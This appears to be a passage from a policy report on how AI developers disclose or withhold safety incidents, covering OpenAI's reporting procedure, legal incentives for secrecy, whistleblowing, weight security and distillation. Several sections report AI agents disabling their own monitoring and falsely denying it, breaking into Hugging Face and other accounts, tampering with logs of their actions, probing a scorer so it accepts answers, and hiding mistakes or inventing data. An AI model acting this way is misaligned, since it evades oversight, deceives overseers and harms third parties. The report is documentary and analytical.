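On 16 September, eleven days after confirming the wiki episode, OpenAI published a procedure for reporting its models' misbehaviour. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, explain how it works. Any employee can flag a suspected case, which safety and alignment teams then review. OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if the case is ready to disclose, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, generally of complex cases that involve third parties, will take longer. An employee who thinks a case should be public but is overruled can take it to senior leadership.

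The deadlines give mixed results when applied to the signs at OpenAI before the Hugging Face intrusion, counting from the day of each sighting. The sighting of 26 May would have led to a public report by 3 June, or by 11 June with a minor investigation, at least a month before the intrusion in either case. A six-day limit starting with the June alert would have run out around 7 July, when the tests resumed. One starting on 5 July would have run out on 13 July, the last day of the intrusion.

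A June report might have helped most inside OpenAI. Writing it would have required somebody to work out what the message board was for, and the leaders who handled the July incident would probably have read it. This is conjecture too, and it assumes that somebody would have flagged the case. The on-call staff who thought in June that the test could continue might not have seen anything worth flagging.

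The slow track is the weakest part of the procedure, because incidents involving third parties include nearly all those in which an outsider urgently needs to know something. A long public investigation does little harm if the company phones the victim on the first day, as OpenAI did with Hugging Face, but much more if the victim also has to wait for the investigation. In its technical report, OpenAI promises to make clear who decides on notifying affected parties, but only "where appropriate".

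OpenAI has also set time limits for its internal response, which could prevent more harm than the publication deadlines. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying behaviour. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under that rule, the ExploitGym run of 27 June should have stopped.

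Along with the procedure, OpenAI published its first six cases. In one, an unreleased model wrote instructions to itself to ignore messages from its developer. In others, models concealed mistakes, invented data, or uploaded files to public websites without asking. Fried and Sabin date the earliest case to October 2025, but OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six as observed in the six months before it was published. If both are right, OpenAI took months to notice some of the behaviour.

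Fortune reported in October, in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*, that OpenAI had published 19 cases by the 16th, most of them from May or June. These are mainly old cases, so they are little evidence of whether OpenAI will meet its deadlines for new ones. To check that, outsiders need each report to give the date an employee flagged the case.

On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that the company suggested the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. OpenAI published the cases before it could explain them, which is the right order when other developers' agents might be doing the same thing.

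### Early reports that were wrong

Companies often defend a delay by saying that early reports can be wrong, and several reports in 2026 were. OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to ExploitGym. METR and Redwood Research later told Forlini that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that it would accept those answers as legitimately earned.

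OpenAI also referred at first to a "pre-release model", then said a week later that it had never intended to release the model. In the same update, it disclosed that the agents had also got into four accounts on other online services.

Anthropic also had to revise its account. On 30 July it reported three incidents, which it thought were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By 9 September it had disclosed a fourth. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that month, it judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

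Somebody who believed OpenAI's first account might have concluded that developers should hide test answers more carefully. The later account is more worrying because the agents also tried to tamper with the records of their own actions, and developers rely on such records to supervise agents. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the records its graders and monitors use. Forlini's article appeared five weeks after the first statement, and by then cheating was the common explanation in the press.

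But the errors were mostly about why the agents had acted, which the victims didn't need to know. Hugging Face needed to know whose agents had broken in and which credentials they had taken. OpenAI could tell it this on 20 July, and Hugging Face could immediately check the answer against its own records. A company can pass on such facts within hours and take a month over the explanation, provided it makes clear which is which.

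False alarms are a more serious objection. Suppose only one warning in five is real, and each takes a day of changing passwords and searching logs. The recipient then spends five days for every real intrusion it learns about. That is worthwhile for a company whose credentials have been in somebody else's test log since April, but it wouldn't be for a volunteer who runs a small website and receives such warnings every week. Developers should therefore still check warnings enough to keep false ones rare.

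Waiting for a complete account would also have been risky. If Anthropic had said nothing until it published its fuller assessment in September, the two organisations it reached in July would have spent at least another month using credentials that Claude might have taken.

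## Why companies withhold: competition, liability and silence agreements

Outsiders have to rely on a company's public statements, its court filings and its employees' accounts to infer why it kept something secret. All of this evidence is biased, though a reason that embarrasses the person giving it is usually more credible than one that flatters them.

### Two reasons in one sentence

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) ran to 98 pages but left out the model's size and design, the hardware and computing power used, and how OpenAI assembled the data and trained the model. OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models, but did not say which details it withheld for which reason.

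OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, said the company was secretive primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment" (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says...*). He said safety would become a reason later, when models could easily do serious harm. The next month, in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he argued that releasing powerful future models openly would be irresponsible, but acknowledged that current ones weren't that capable.

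Sutskever's admission that safety was the lesser reason is good evidence about 2023, because he had little to gain from it. Some of the omitted details, such as the model's carbon footprint, would hardly have helped an attacker. OpenAI also planned to give further technical details to outside advisers, so it didn't consider them too dangerous to share.

OpenAI's case is weaker evidence about companies in 2026. Models can now find and exploit software flaws on their own, so Sutskever's second reason, safety, applies to them. A company that gives the same two reasons today may be more sincere about safety than OpenAI was then, but outsiders still can't tell how much each reason influences its decision.

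### Late and missing safety reports

Competition can also delay reports that contain nothing a rival could copy, because waiting for them to be written postpones a launch. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual safety report. According to Fortune (2025), critics said this broke promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. According to Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*, the safety results appeared weeks later, and OpenAI never published such a report for GPT-4.1. In July xAI released Grok 4 with no public safety results and didn't answer questions about whether any would follow, Fortune (2025) reported.

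Google described its model as experimental, and OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 didn't need a report because it wasn't a frontier model. Neither company claimed that publication would be dangerous. Transformer notes that the 2023 promise didn't clearly require a report on the day of release. Still, for several weeks nobody outside Google could tell whether it had tested the model and was slow to write up the results, or hadn't finished testing.

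Even a report published on time can lack results because the company never ran the tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the tests that eight companies reported for their models. Anthropic had tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 extensively for biological risks but not for chemical ones, so it had no chemical results to withhold.

By 2026 the most obvious gaps had narrowed. xAI had been publishing short reports on its models since 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading companies had published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. But some frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the index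 gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades.

OpenAI has also changed its position on disclosure laws, asking California in August to toughen a safety law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company that fears losing ground by disclosing more than its rivals has good reason to want a rule that binds them all, though OpenAI also needed goodwill after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Three weeks later, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). No court had ruled on the accusation.

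### How trade-secret law rewards secrecy

In the United States, information qualifies as a trade secret if its value comes from others not knowing it and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Unlike a patent, which requires the inventor to publish the invention, trade secret protection ends permanently if the company publishes the information, and it may end if the company is careless. The safest policy is therefore to treat almost everything as confidential, including information that has no value to competitors.

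xAI described such a policy in xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). All its employees sign confidentiality terms, and its policy treats every part of the development process as non-public. Employees can see only the datasets they need, and their access ends with the project. xAI listed these precautions to convince a judge that it owned trade secrets. But a rule that covers every part of development presumably also covers the safety problems that come up along the way.

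The motion was part of xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law that took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, how much there is, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned it.

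xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and published a brief summary the next day. It argued that rivals who knew its sources would immediately acquire whatever they were missing, and that consumers care how well a model works, not what went into it. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, describes how Judge Jesus Bernal dealt with xAI's three claims when he refused on 4 March to suspend the law:

| xAI's claim | xAI's argument | The judge's response |
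|---|---|---|
| Taking of property | Publication would destroy its trade secrets without compensation | Datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI hadn't shown that its own were unusual |
| Free speech | California can't force a company to describe how it builds its product | A "distinct possibility" of success, which wasn't enough |
| Vagueness | The law doesn't define "dataset" or say how much detail it requires | xAI used the word without difficulty, and the claim was premature |

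xAI appealed. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that the appeal court heard the case on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November, so the law remains in force. California maintains that it wants only general descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a single secret it would have to reveal. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that supports the state, compared the summaries to an ingredient label. One of the appeal judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand such information would end.

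xAI backed its motion with sworn declarations, which makes outright invention unlikely. But the company needed to persuade the court that its secrets were valuable, so it had every reason to exaggerate. The judge complained of xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI could answer that it can't describe a secret in detail without giving it away, though courts can keep such evidence sealed.

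The summaries published so far suggest that both sides expect too much of the law. The legal commentator Julius Hattingh notes that OpenAI and Anthropic complied, but OpenAI's summary would be of very little use to a rival. According to Popular AI, it lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and gives about 2018 as the start of collection.

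A safety auditor couldn't use such a summary to check whether a developer had removed data that might help someone make biological or chemical weapons. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a briefing from a policy group that supports the law, says removing such data is probably the best safeguard against this misuse. A sentence about what the developer had filtered out, and how thoroughly, would be more useful for security and would probably reveal little about how to build a better model.

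Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad free-speech ruling for xAI on appeal could also undermine safety disclosure requirements in California, New York and Illinois, although a campaigner on California's side thought xAI's chances were low. Judge Bernal distinguished a duty to inform the public from a duty to report to government. If the appeal court does the same, requirements to report confidentially to regulators might survive a ruling that struck down public disclosure requirements.

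### Why admitting a risk can cost more than silence

A company that discloses a risk may lose customers and gives evidence to anyone who later sues. Hiding a known danger can expose it to punitive damages on top of compensation, but only if somebody proves that the company knew.

Suppose, in an invented example, that a model has a flaw with a 5% chance of causing harm for which a court would award $50 million. If the developer knows about the flaw and stays silent, there is a 20% chance that a lawsuit over the harm will uncover this and add $200 million. If the developer publishes the flaw, it loses $5 million in business, but users take precautions that halve the chance of harm. The expected costs, in millions of dollars, are:

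| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | 5 + 2.5% × 50 | 6.25 |
| Know and stay silent | 5% × (50 + 20% × 200) | 4.50 |
| Never test for the flaw | 5% × 50 | 2.50 |

Publishing costs less than staying silent only if the chance of exposure exceeds 37.5%. Never testing costs even less, because then there is nothing to expose. If the developer can fix a flaw quietly for $1 million, the cheapest option is to find and fix it without telling anyone. Anthropic, Google and GitHub may have reasoned this way about the flaws in their GitHub tools, though there is no direct evidence that they did.

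Heavier liability doesn't necessarily make companies more open. If punitive damages rose to $500 million, silence would cost the developer $7.5 million, and it would rather publish. But not testing would still cost only $2.5 million. A court that treated failure to test as negligence in itself would close that gap. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California's legislators dropped liability provisions from SB 53 after industry lobbying.

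Silence can also be very expensive. For decades, tobacco companies hid what they knew about smoking. After lawsuits exposed much of it, the largest companies agreed in 1998 to pay US states more than $200 billion. But most of the managers who chose silence in the 1950s had retired long before then.

### The breach that OpenAI kept to itself

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details about the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. The *New York Times* reported this in July 2024, citing two people familiar with the incident.

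According to the newspaper, executives had told employees and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign government.

The first reason is consistent with breach-notification laws, which generally don't cover a company's own technical secrets. The second is harder to defend, because the FBI was better placed than OpenAI to judge who the hacker was. Other AI developers were likely targets for the same person, and they also received no public warning.

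While working at OpenAI, Leopold Aschenbrenner sent its board a memo arguing that the company wasn't doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, and he said the memo was part of the reason. OpenAI denied this and disputed his description of its security. He had inside knowledge but also a grievance, so his account is better evidence that employees disagreed about security than of how secure the company was.

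If OpenAI's executives worried about the company's reputation, they probably overestimated the risk. Three months after the newspaper's report, investors put $6.6 billion into the company at a valuation of $157 billion.

### What a stock-market listing changes

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must file a document describing the main risks of investing in it. Investors can sue if the document contains an important falsehood or omits a required fact, which makes it more trustworthy than a blog post. These filings also tend to list every conceivable risk, which protects the company but doesn't help readers tell serious risks from remote ones.

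In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie v. Moab* that a listed company doesn't violate the main anti-fraud rule through silence alone, but can violate it with a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to say nothing about a risk rather than publish a partial account.

Listed companies must also report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. But the rule covers incidents that endanger the company's own systems or the information on them, so a developer might not have to report that its AI agent broke into somebody else's network, even if the victim urgently needs to know.

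A listed company may also delay disclosing a flaw to protect its share price. Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal found in 2007 that a software vendor's share price fell by about 0.6% on average when a flaw in its product became public, and by more if no patch was available. A vendor therefore loses less if it waits until it has a patch. For AI flaws that have no clean fix, that wait could be very long.

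Anthropic's preparations for a listing give some early evidence. In an amended filing for its share offering on 10 November 2026, the company said it had met its own safety threshold for AI-accelerated progress, "based on what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed. In August it had said publicly that the speed-up was still less than twofold. Investors' lawyers may have insisted on a clearer statement, but METR had criticised the August wording five days before the filing, so the new statement may have had nothing to do with the listing.

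The filings also contain facts that make the company look good. Infobae reported in October, in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*, that Anthropic had given this figure in a securities filing. The company told investors how much work its models were doing while it was removing evidence about their effect on research speed from METR's assessment. The two decisions are compatible, since rivals would learn less from the share of code Claude wrote than from detailed research data. But a company that chose its disclosures partly to attract investors would probably make the same decisions.

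### What employees may say

Employees could correct a misleading account, but companies have sometimes used money to keep them silent. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made this promise. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for many were worth far more than their salary.

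Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign and expected to give up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that the company had never taken back anyone's shares. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and were signed by executives, including Altman. OpenAI removed the terms and released former employees from their promises.

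Even if OpenAI never took any shares, the threat could have silenced former employees, because they could not know that the company wouldn't carry it out. These agreements also distort the evidence outsiders rely on. If ten people leave with serious concerns and nine sign, outsiders hear from only one, whom the company can easily describe as an isolated critic. Kokotajlo's willingness to lose so much money is strong evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right.

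In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They said that if this process didn't exist or had failed, employees should be free to go public without retaliation, while protecting trade secrets as far as possible.

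Their main argument was that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes or other violations, whereas many of the risks that worried them weren't illegal. During the 2026 incidents at OpenAI, for example, an engineer who saw agents leaving notes for one another on a company server in May would have had trouble naming a law that anyone had broken.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which state officials commissioned from a group of academics, recommended whistleblower protection as a way of getting information that developers don't volunteer (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). SB 53 introduced some whistleblower protections in January 2026. Developers may not punish covered employees for telling the authorities or a manager about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. The largest developers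 must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep whoever made the report informed.

The law defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. The engineer who saw the notes might not have been protected, because she might not have worked on safety and the notes didn't obviously indicate a catastrophic risk.

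The internal channel could matter more in a case like hers, because it gives an engineer another way to reach senior management if no one answers a ticket.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. As introduced, it would protect contractors as well as employees, cover reports of security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal AI technology, and prevent companies from making people sign away these rights. US trade-secret law already protects people who confidentially report a suspected violation of law to the government or a lawyer, but it doesn't protect them if they report a danger that breaks no law.

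Employees also need to know their own company's rules. In July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), OpenAI was the only company assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and it did so only after the press exposed its restrictive terms.

### What rivals tell one another

Developers have a private channel for warnings. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in March 2025 that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Its members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Because only members receive the information, a company can warn its main rivals without telling attackers.

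Outsiders can't easily judge the agreement's effect because the exchanges are confidential, but the events of 2026 suggest that it has limits. Anthropic searched its test records after OpenAI's public statement of 21 July. By then, OpenAI staff had known for eight weeks that agents were reaching the internet. If OpenAI sent a warning through the Forum before the statement, it didn't prompt Anthropic to search. More likely, nobody sent one, since the employees who saw the problem hadn't managed to alert even their own leadership.

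Companies also worry about antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. This worry seems exaggerated for ordinary security warnings. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Congress added an explicit exemption the next year, though it let the exemption lapse for six weeks in 2025. Neither the 2014 statement nor the exemption was written with AI agents in mind, so a warning that agents had learned to cooperate might be less clearly covered than one about a flaw in a server. But such a warning would contain nothing about prices or customers, and it seems unlikely to reduce competition.

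An agreement to limit what companies build is legally riskier, because consumers might get worse products. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a similar agreement, under which AI companies would limit how far their models may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Government backing would probably make such an agreement much safer legally.

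OpenAI suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A model that gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight on average, using the geometric mean, has a perplexity of 8. Rivals can compare their figures only if they test on the same text and adjust for differences in how their models divide it into tokens.

Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. He also argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions.

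On the same day, Anthropic refused to give a British parliamentary committee the evidence it had removed from METR's assessment, because the material might speed up other developers. The company evidently thinks it can publish some measures of capability without helping rivals much. A perplexity score shows roughly how good a model is, but not how its developer achieved that. Under the race models, though, even knowing how good a model is could make rivals more or less careful, depending on how close they are.

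### Does openness cost market position?

Google's experience is the best evidence that publishing research can help a competitor. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI built its GPT models on that design, and ChatGPT's success in late 2022 took Google by surprise.

Google has since become more guarded. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back some research papers on generative AI for six months. A current employee told the newspaper that the company had also stopped a paper showing Gemini was less capable or less safe than its rivals. A person close to the company said it didn't block papers about security vulnerabilities. Both sources were anonymous, so readers can't easily judge between them. If the employee was right, Google stopped that paper to protect its sales rather than its technology,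 because describing Gemini's weaknesses wouldn't have helped anyone build a better model.

OpenAI kept the methods behind GPT-4 secret, but within about a year of its release, Google and Anthropic had models that matched it on many tests. They might have caught up sooner if OpenAI had published a full description, but nobody can say how much sooner.

Openness can be an advantage for a challenger. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model and a detailed account of how the model was trained. DeepSeek's app soon became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. The company had little market share to lose and could attract a lot of attention, so the same choice wouldn't necessarily suit a market leader.

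These examples all concern technology, and there is much less evidence that companies lose customers by publishing safety results or incidents. Anthropic had the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, which praised its transparency, and it remains one of the strongest developers. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and gained no obvious commercial benefit from disclosing less. This comparison is weak, because it is easier for a successful company to be open and the grades measure much more than disclosure.

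AI companies hire one another's engineers, so they may already know much of what their rivals withhold. xAI accused OpenAI of poaching its employees to get confidential information, including source code. In June 2026 a judge dismissed the case for the second time, ruling that asking a new employee about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). An engineer who changes jobs can't lawfully take the code but still remembers which approaches failed. Customers, regulators and the owners of systems that an AI agent might break into can't learn this through hiring, so secrecy probably keeps more from them than from competitors.

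## What withholding protects

A company that keeps a secret for selfish reasons may also have a good reason to keep it. Some of what AI developers hold could do serious harm if misused, and some of that harm would be permanent.

### A copy nobody can recall

Secrecy is easiest to justify for model weights. A company can't switch off a stolen model, correct it or see how the thief uses it, and the thief can train away the model's refusals.

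Stealing a model is also far cheaper than building one. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. RAND also counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models among the most capable of their time.

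RAND interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 ways to get at weights, from bribing an employee to exploiting unknown software flaws. It then described five security levels, each of which includes the measures of the levels below it:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the added measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor authentication, access logs |
| 2 | Professionals making untargeted or moderate efforts | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
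| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

In 2024 RAND considered the fifth level impossible to reach, and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to get there.

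The limit on how fast data can leave works because weights are much larger than the text a model produces. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte. A thief with a connection of 10 gigabits per second could copy them in about 13 minutes. If the hardware let out only one megabyte per second, copying would take nearly 12 days, and the company might notice. The same limit would still let out about 250,000 tokens per second, enough to serve 5,000 customers at once. A popular chatbot has many more customers than that, which may be why RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about whether such limits are practical.

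These measures all work even if attackers know about them, and RAND published the whole list. A developer can therefore keep its weights secret and still let an auditor state publicly which level it has reached. The details of a company's defences are more sensitive, but customers and regulators don't need them to know whether a criminal gang could steal the model.

No developer seems to have confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights. This is only weak evidence that none have been stolen, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. Developers are worried about theft. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have recruited former intelligence staff. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*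 (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) describes how an alleged attempt to make secret recordings at OpenAI has also drawn attention to insider threats.

Research ideas are even harder to guard than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a spy can steal some ideas through a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom a US jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing AI trade secrets, had pasted text from company files into a note-taking app, a method that would not work for a terabyte of weights.

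The main defence that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend is to divide knowledge among employees so that few people see a complete idea. This can harm safety by making it harder for warnings to spread through the company. The leaders who handled OpenAI's July incident were already unaware of what another team had seen in May. A company that tightens its internal secrecy should therefore exempt reports of what a model did, which employees can usually share without explaining how it was trained.

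### Distillation and hidden reasoning

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In 2026, American developers accused Chinese rivals of distilling American models without permission and on a huge scale.

In February, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. That month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. In June, Anthropic complained to two senators about Alibaba. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) puts the number of exchanges at 28.8 million between 22 April and 5 June.

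Anthropic published larger numbers in September, which EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) collects. They cover periods of different lengths, so daily averages are easier to compare:

| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
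| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The June complaint implied about 640,000 exchanges a day for Alibaba. Either the campaign grew after Anthropic complained or Anthropic got better at recognising it.

Some of the evidence is specific. Anthropic says it matched account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. But outsiders can't check this. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless and distillation a common practice. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* mentions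 other, unnamed critics who found it hypocritical for a company that trains on other people's copyrighted work to object to distillation.

The US government supported the accusations in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation, which the NSA, CISA and the FBI published in September 2026. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models from which DeepSeek took data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out that September. DeepSeek may well have distilled them later, but the advisory's dates are wrong, and readers can't check the evidence behind its other claims.

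The security argument against distillation is that a distilled copy acquires the original model's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of Zhipu, which it says distilled the hacking abilities of leading American models. The worry is reasonable, but it applies equally to a company that develops the same abilities itself and releases them carelessly. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in preventing distillation. Osmonbekov's *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (2026) connects the dispute to investors' interest in whether the company can defend its lead.

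Developers cite distillation as a reason to hide their models' reasoning, the text a model writes while working out an answer. Anthropic tested how much hiding it helps, and 许 (2026) reports the results in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. A model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

How much protection that represents depends on the copy's score before distillation. Hiding the full reasoning prevented 83% of the gain if that score was 70%, but only 42% if it was 60%.

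Anthropic says its newer defences have cut the data that distillers harvest by about 90 to 99%. The figure presumably leaves out any harvesting that Anthropic fails to recognise. The defences include classifiers that block attempts to extract reasoning, limits on accounts that keep trying, and bans, some imposed within two hours. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning distillers away. It also published a description of the defences so that other developers would adopt similar ones, which suggests it doesn't think the defences depend on secrecy.

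Hidden reasoning can still leak. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in October the security firm Xint disclosed a flaw at OpenAI that could have made distillation from hidden reasoning cheaper.

The agencies advise developers to subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, which could itself create a security problem. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing it, and if the customer is writing software, those answers could contain vulnerabilities. Refusing openly is safer because the customer can at least complain.

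The distillation argument justifies hiding reasoning from accounts that could collect it in bulk, but it's a poor reason to keep reasoning out of an incident report. OpenAI limited METR's published report to 30 passages of reasoning. Even 100 passages averaging 200 words would total only about 27,000 tokens, while the agencies accuse distillers of taking billions. A rival could hardly train on so little text, though a few passages might reveal something else of value, such as how OpenAI trained the model.

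### When the defenders have no patch

Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because they can fix it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe warned AI researchers not to assume the same of their own work. They asked whether attackers could use the knowledge and would have got it anyway. For defenders, they asked whether a solution exists, whether anyone has the resources to find it, and how hard it is to spread.

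The effect of publication depends heavily on whether a fix is available. Suppose publication doubles the number of attacks. If it also leads 80% of potential victims to protect themselves, successful attacks fall to 40% of their previous level (2 × 0.2). If only 10% can protect themselves, successful attacks rise to 180% (2 × 0.9).

In biology, publishing dangerous details often helps attackers more than defenders. A working recipe for a dangerous virus helps an attacker immediately, whereas a vaccine can take months or years to develop and has to reach millions of people. Some computer systems have a similar problem. A hospital may be unable to update an old scanner without taking it out of use, so a finished exploit for it helps attackers far more than it helps the hospital.

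Shevlane and Dafoe didn't conclude that AI research should be secret by default, and their questions can also be used to identify secrets that are no longer worth keeping. If any competent attacker can get the same help from a model that anyone can download, withholding that help mainly inconveniences defenders. This is increasingly important for hacking, because cheaper models are catching up. In August, Johnson (2026) reported in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that researchers were increasingly worried about these models.

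### Claude Mythos and the first 50 organisations

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release. It gave access to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and the security company CrowdStrike, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

Mythos had found thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers, including one that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. It turned flaws in Firefox into 181 working attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous best model. If everyone had received the model on the same day, attackers could have started using it before vendors had fixed anything. Early access gave vendors a head start, which Mozilla used to fix a large batch of Firefox flaws that month.

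Anthropic kept Mythos from the public but announced what it could do, so even a hospital without access learned that attackers might soon have a similar tool.

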